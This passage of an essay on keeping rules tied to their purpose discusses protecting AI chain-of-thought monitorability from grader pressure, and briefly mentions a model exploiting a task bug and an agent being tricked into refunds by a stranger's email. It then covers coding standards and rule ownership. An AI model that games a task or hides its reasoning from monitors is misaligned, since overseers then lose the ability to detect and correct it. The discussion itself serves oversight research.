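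But a program checks only what it was written to check. OpenAI's system detects graders that had access to the reasoning, while the purpose of the rule is to keep the reasoning informative. Redwood describes two other ways the reasoning could become less informative. A company may train a new model on text from an older one whose reasoning was already unreliable, or training on the final answers may change how the model reasons. The reviewer thinks either could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, and warns activists and companies not to concentrate too much on this one rule.

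Mowshowitz also counts an even less direct influence as pressure on the reasoning. Suppose engineers read the chain of thought, discover that a model is exploiting a bug in a task, and fix the bug. No grader has seen the reasoning, but the next round of training still depends on what the engineers read. OpenAI acknowledged the possibility of such an effect in its 2025 work, though it had found no evidence of one. Banning this kind of influence altogether would mean never acting on what the monitor finds, which would defeat the purpose of having one.

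To bring a check closer to a rule's purpose, engineers could alter the reasoning in a sample of attempts, leave everything else the same, and see whether the score changes. This tests whether the reasoning influences the grader, regardless of how it reached the grader. The monitorability tests are closer still, because they measure what the rule is meant to protect. But they are slower and less certain than scanning for a forbidden input, so a company has good reason to use both the tests and the scan.

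An automated check can enforce a rule's wording without serving its purpose. A typical password composition check accepts "Password123!" but rejects twenty random lowercase letters, which would be practically impossible to guess. Software also keeps applying a rule, good or bad, until someone changes it. Password systems still run these checks after NIST has withdrawn the advice behind them, and fairness toolkits may likewise go on applying the four-fifths threshold.

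Programmers have used this kind of enforcement for longer. MISRA C is a set of rules for writing software in the language C, originally for cars, and tools can scan a program and list the lines that break the rules. In *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (2008), Boogerd and Moonen compared these violations with the lines that turned out to be involved in faults in one industrial project. Only a small minority of the rules identified faulty lines significantly better than chance.

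Boogerd and Moonen point out that any change to a program might introduce a new fault. A manager who demands zero violations of a rule could therefore make the software worse. Suppose a tool lists 1,000 violations and each correction has a 1% chance of introducing a fault. Correcting them all would introduce about ten faults, which is worthwhile only if it also removes more than ten of similar seriousness.

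The other rules in the study may still be useful. The data would not include faults that programmers prevented by following a rule as they wrote the code, and some rules may be meant to make code easier to read or to move to another machine. But the results are a good reason for a company to compare its own violations with its own faults before deciding which rules a tool should enforce. This comparison is the evaluation step in Hale and Borys's cycle, and a tool that records every violation makes it much easier.

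### Cheaper measures

Most companies can't build a system like OpenAI's for every rule, but they can add a few lines to the rule itself. The retailer's might read:

*A person approves every refund over $50. Reason: an email from a stranger can trick the agent into paying. Owner: the head of payments. Review: every March, and whenever the agent gets a new tool.*

A line giving the reason for a rule helps people with cases the rule doesn't name. For example, some services used to send a code to a customer's phone and ask her to approve the login if the code matched the one on her screen. NIST no longer accepts this, and explains in a short note that attackers send request after request until someone approves one to make them stop. An engineer who reads the note can see that a plain "approve" button for refunds may have the same weakness, although the rule is about logging in. This example doesn't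 test whether giving reasons improves decisions, and the wheel experiment in Lille suggests that a partial explanation can also narrow what people look for.

If a rule has a named owner, people know whom to tell when it doesn't fit, and the owner can revise it. Researchers outside Anthropic who discussed the company's error guessed that many teams were building training tasks and that nobody was responsible for keeping the reasoning hidden from the grader in all of them. If they are right, an owner might have prevented the error.

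A review date makes someone look at the rule even if nothing has gone wrong. A date alone may be too slow for AI, so the retailer's version also names an event. The review could become another form to sign, as the "Take 5" card did. If a review is overdue, it is safer to keep the rule in force and tell the owner's manager than to let the rule expire automatically, because a busy owner might let a necessary protection lapse. There appears to be no controlled test of whether owners or review dates keep a rule close to its purpose.

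Asking readers what a rule means has somewhat better support. Perneger's survey about the Swiss cheese model showed that questions can expose disagreements among people who all say they know an idea well, but it did not test whether the answers lead to a better rule.

Rule writers should ask readers to decide specific cases, because someone can repeat a rule without knowing what it requires. The retailer could ask its staff whether the agent may issue two refunds of $30 to the same customer, or store credit worth $80. If a third of the staff misread the rule, asking five of them gives an 87% chance of finding at least one who does. If only one in ten misreads it, asking five gives a 41% chance, and reaching 90% takes 22 people.

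Writers can use a language model to quickly check how a short phrase might be read. Worley (2023), in *Extrapolating from Five Words*, gave Claude short phrases about his philosophical interests and asked what they meant. Replacing "matters" with "important" changed the answer in ways he found useful. But the answers also depended on how he asked, and one attributed to him a view he would never want readers to take away.

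This was an informal trial with a handful of prompts, and Worley did not compare Claude's readings with people's. A model may also have read the original document during training. If the retailer's developer asks a model what "Agents Rule of Two" means, it might recite Meta's full definition, which a new colleague who has seen only the name could not do. She would learn more by giving the model only the sentence her colleagues will see, without the rule's name, and asking it to decide the same refund cases. If it gets one wrong, she can reword the rule before taking up anyone's time, but she should still try the final version on a few people who will have to follow it.
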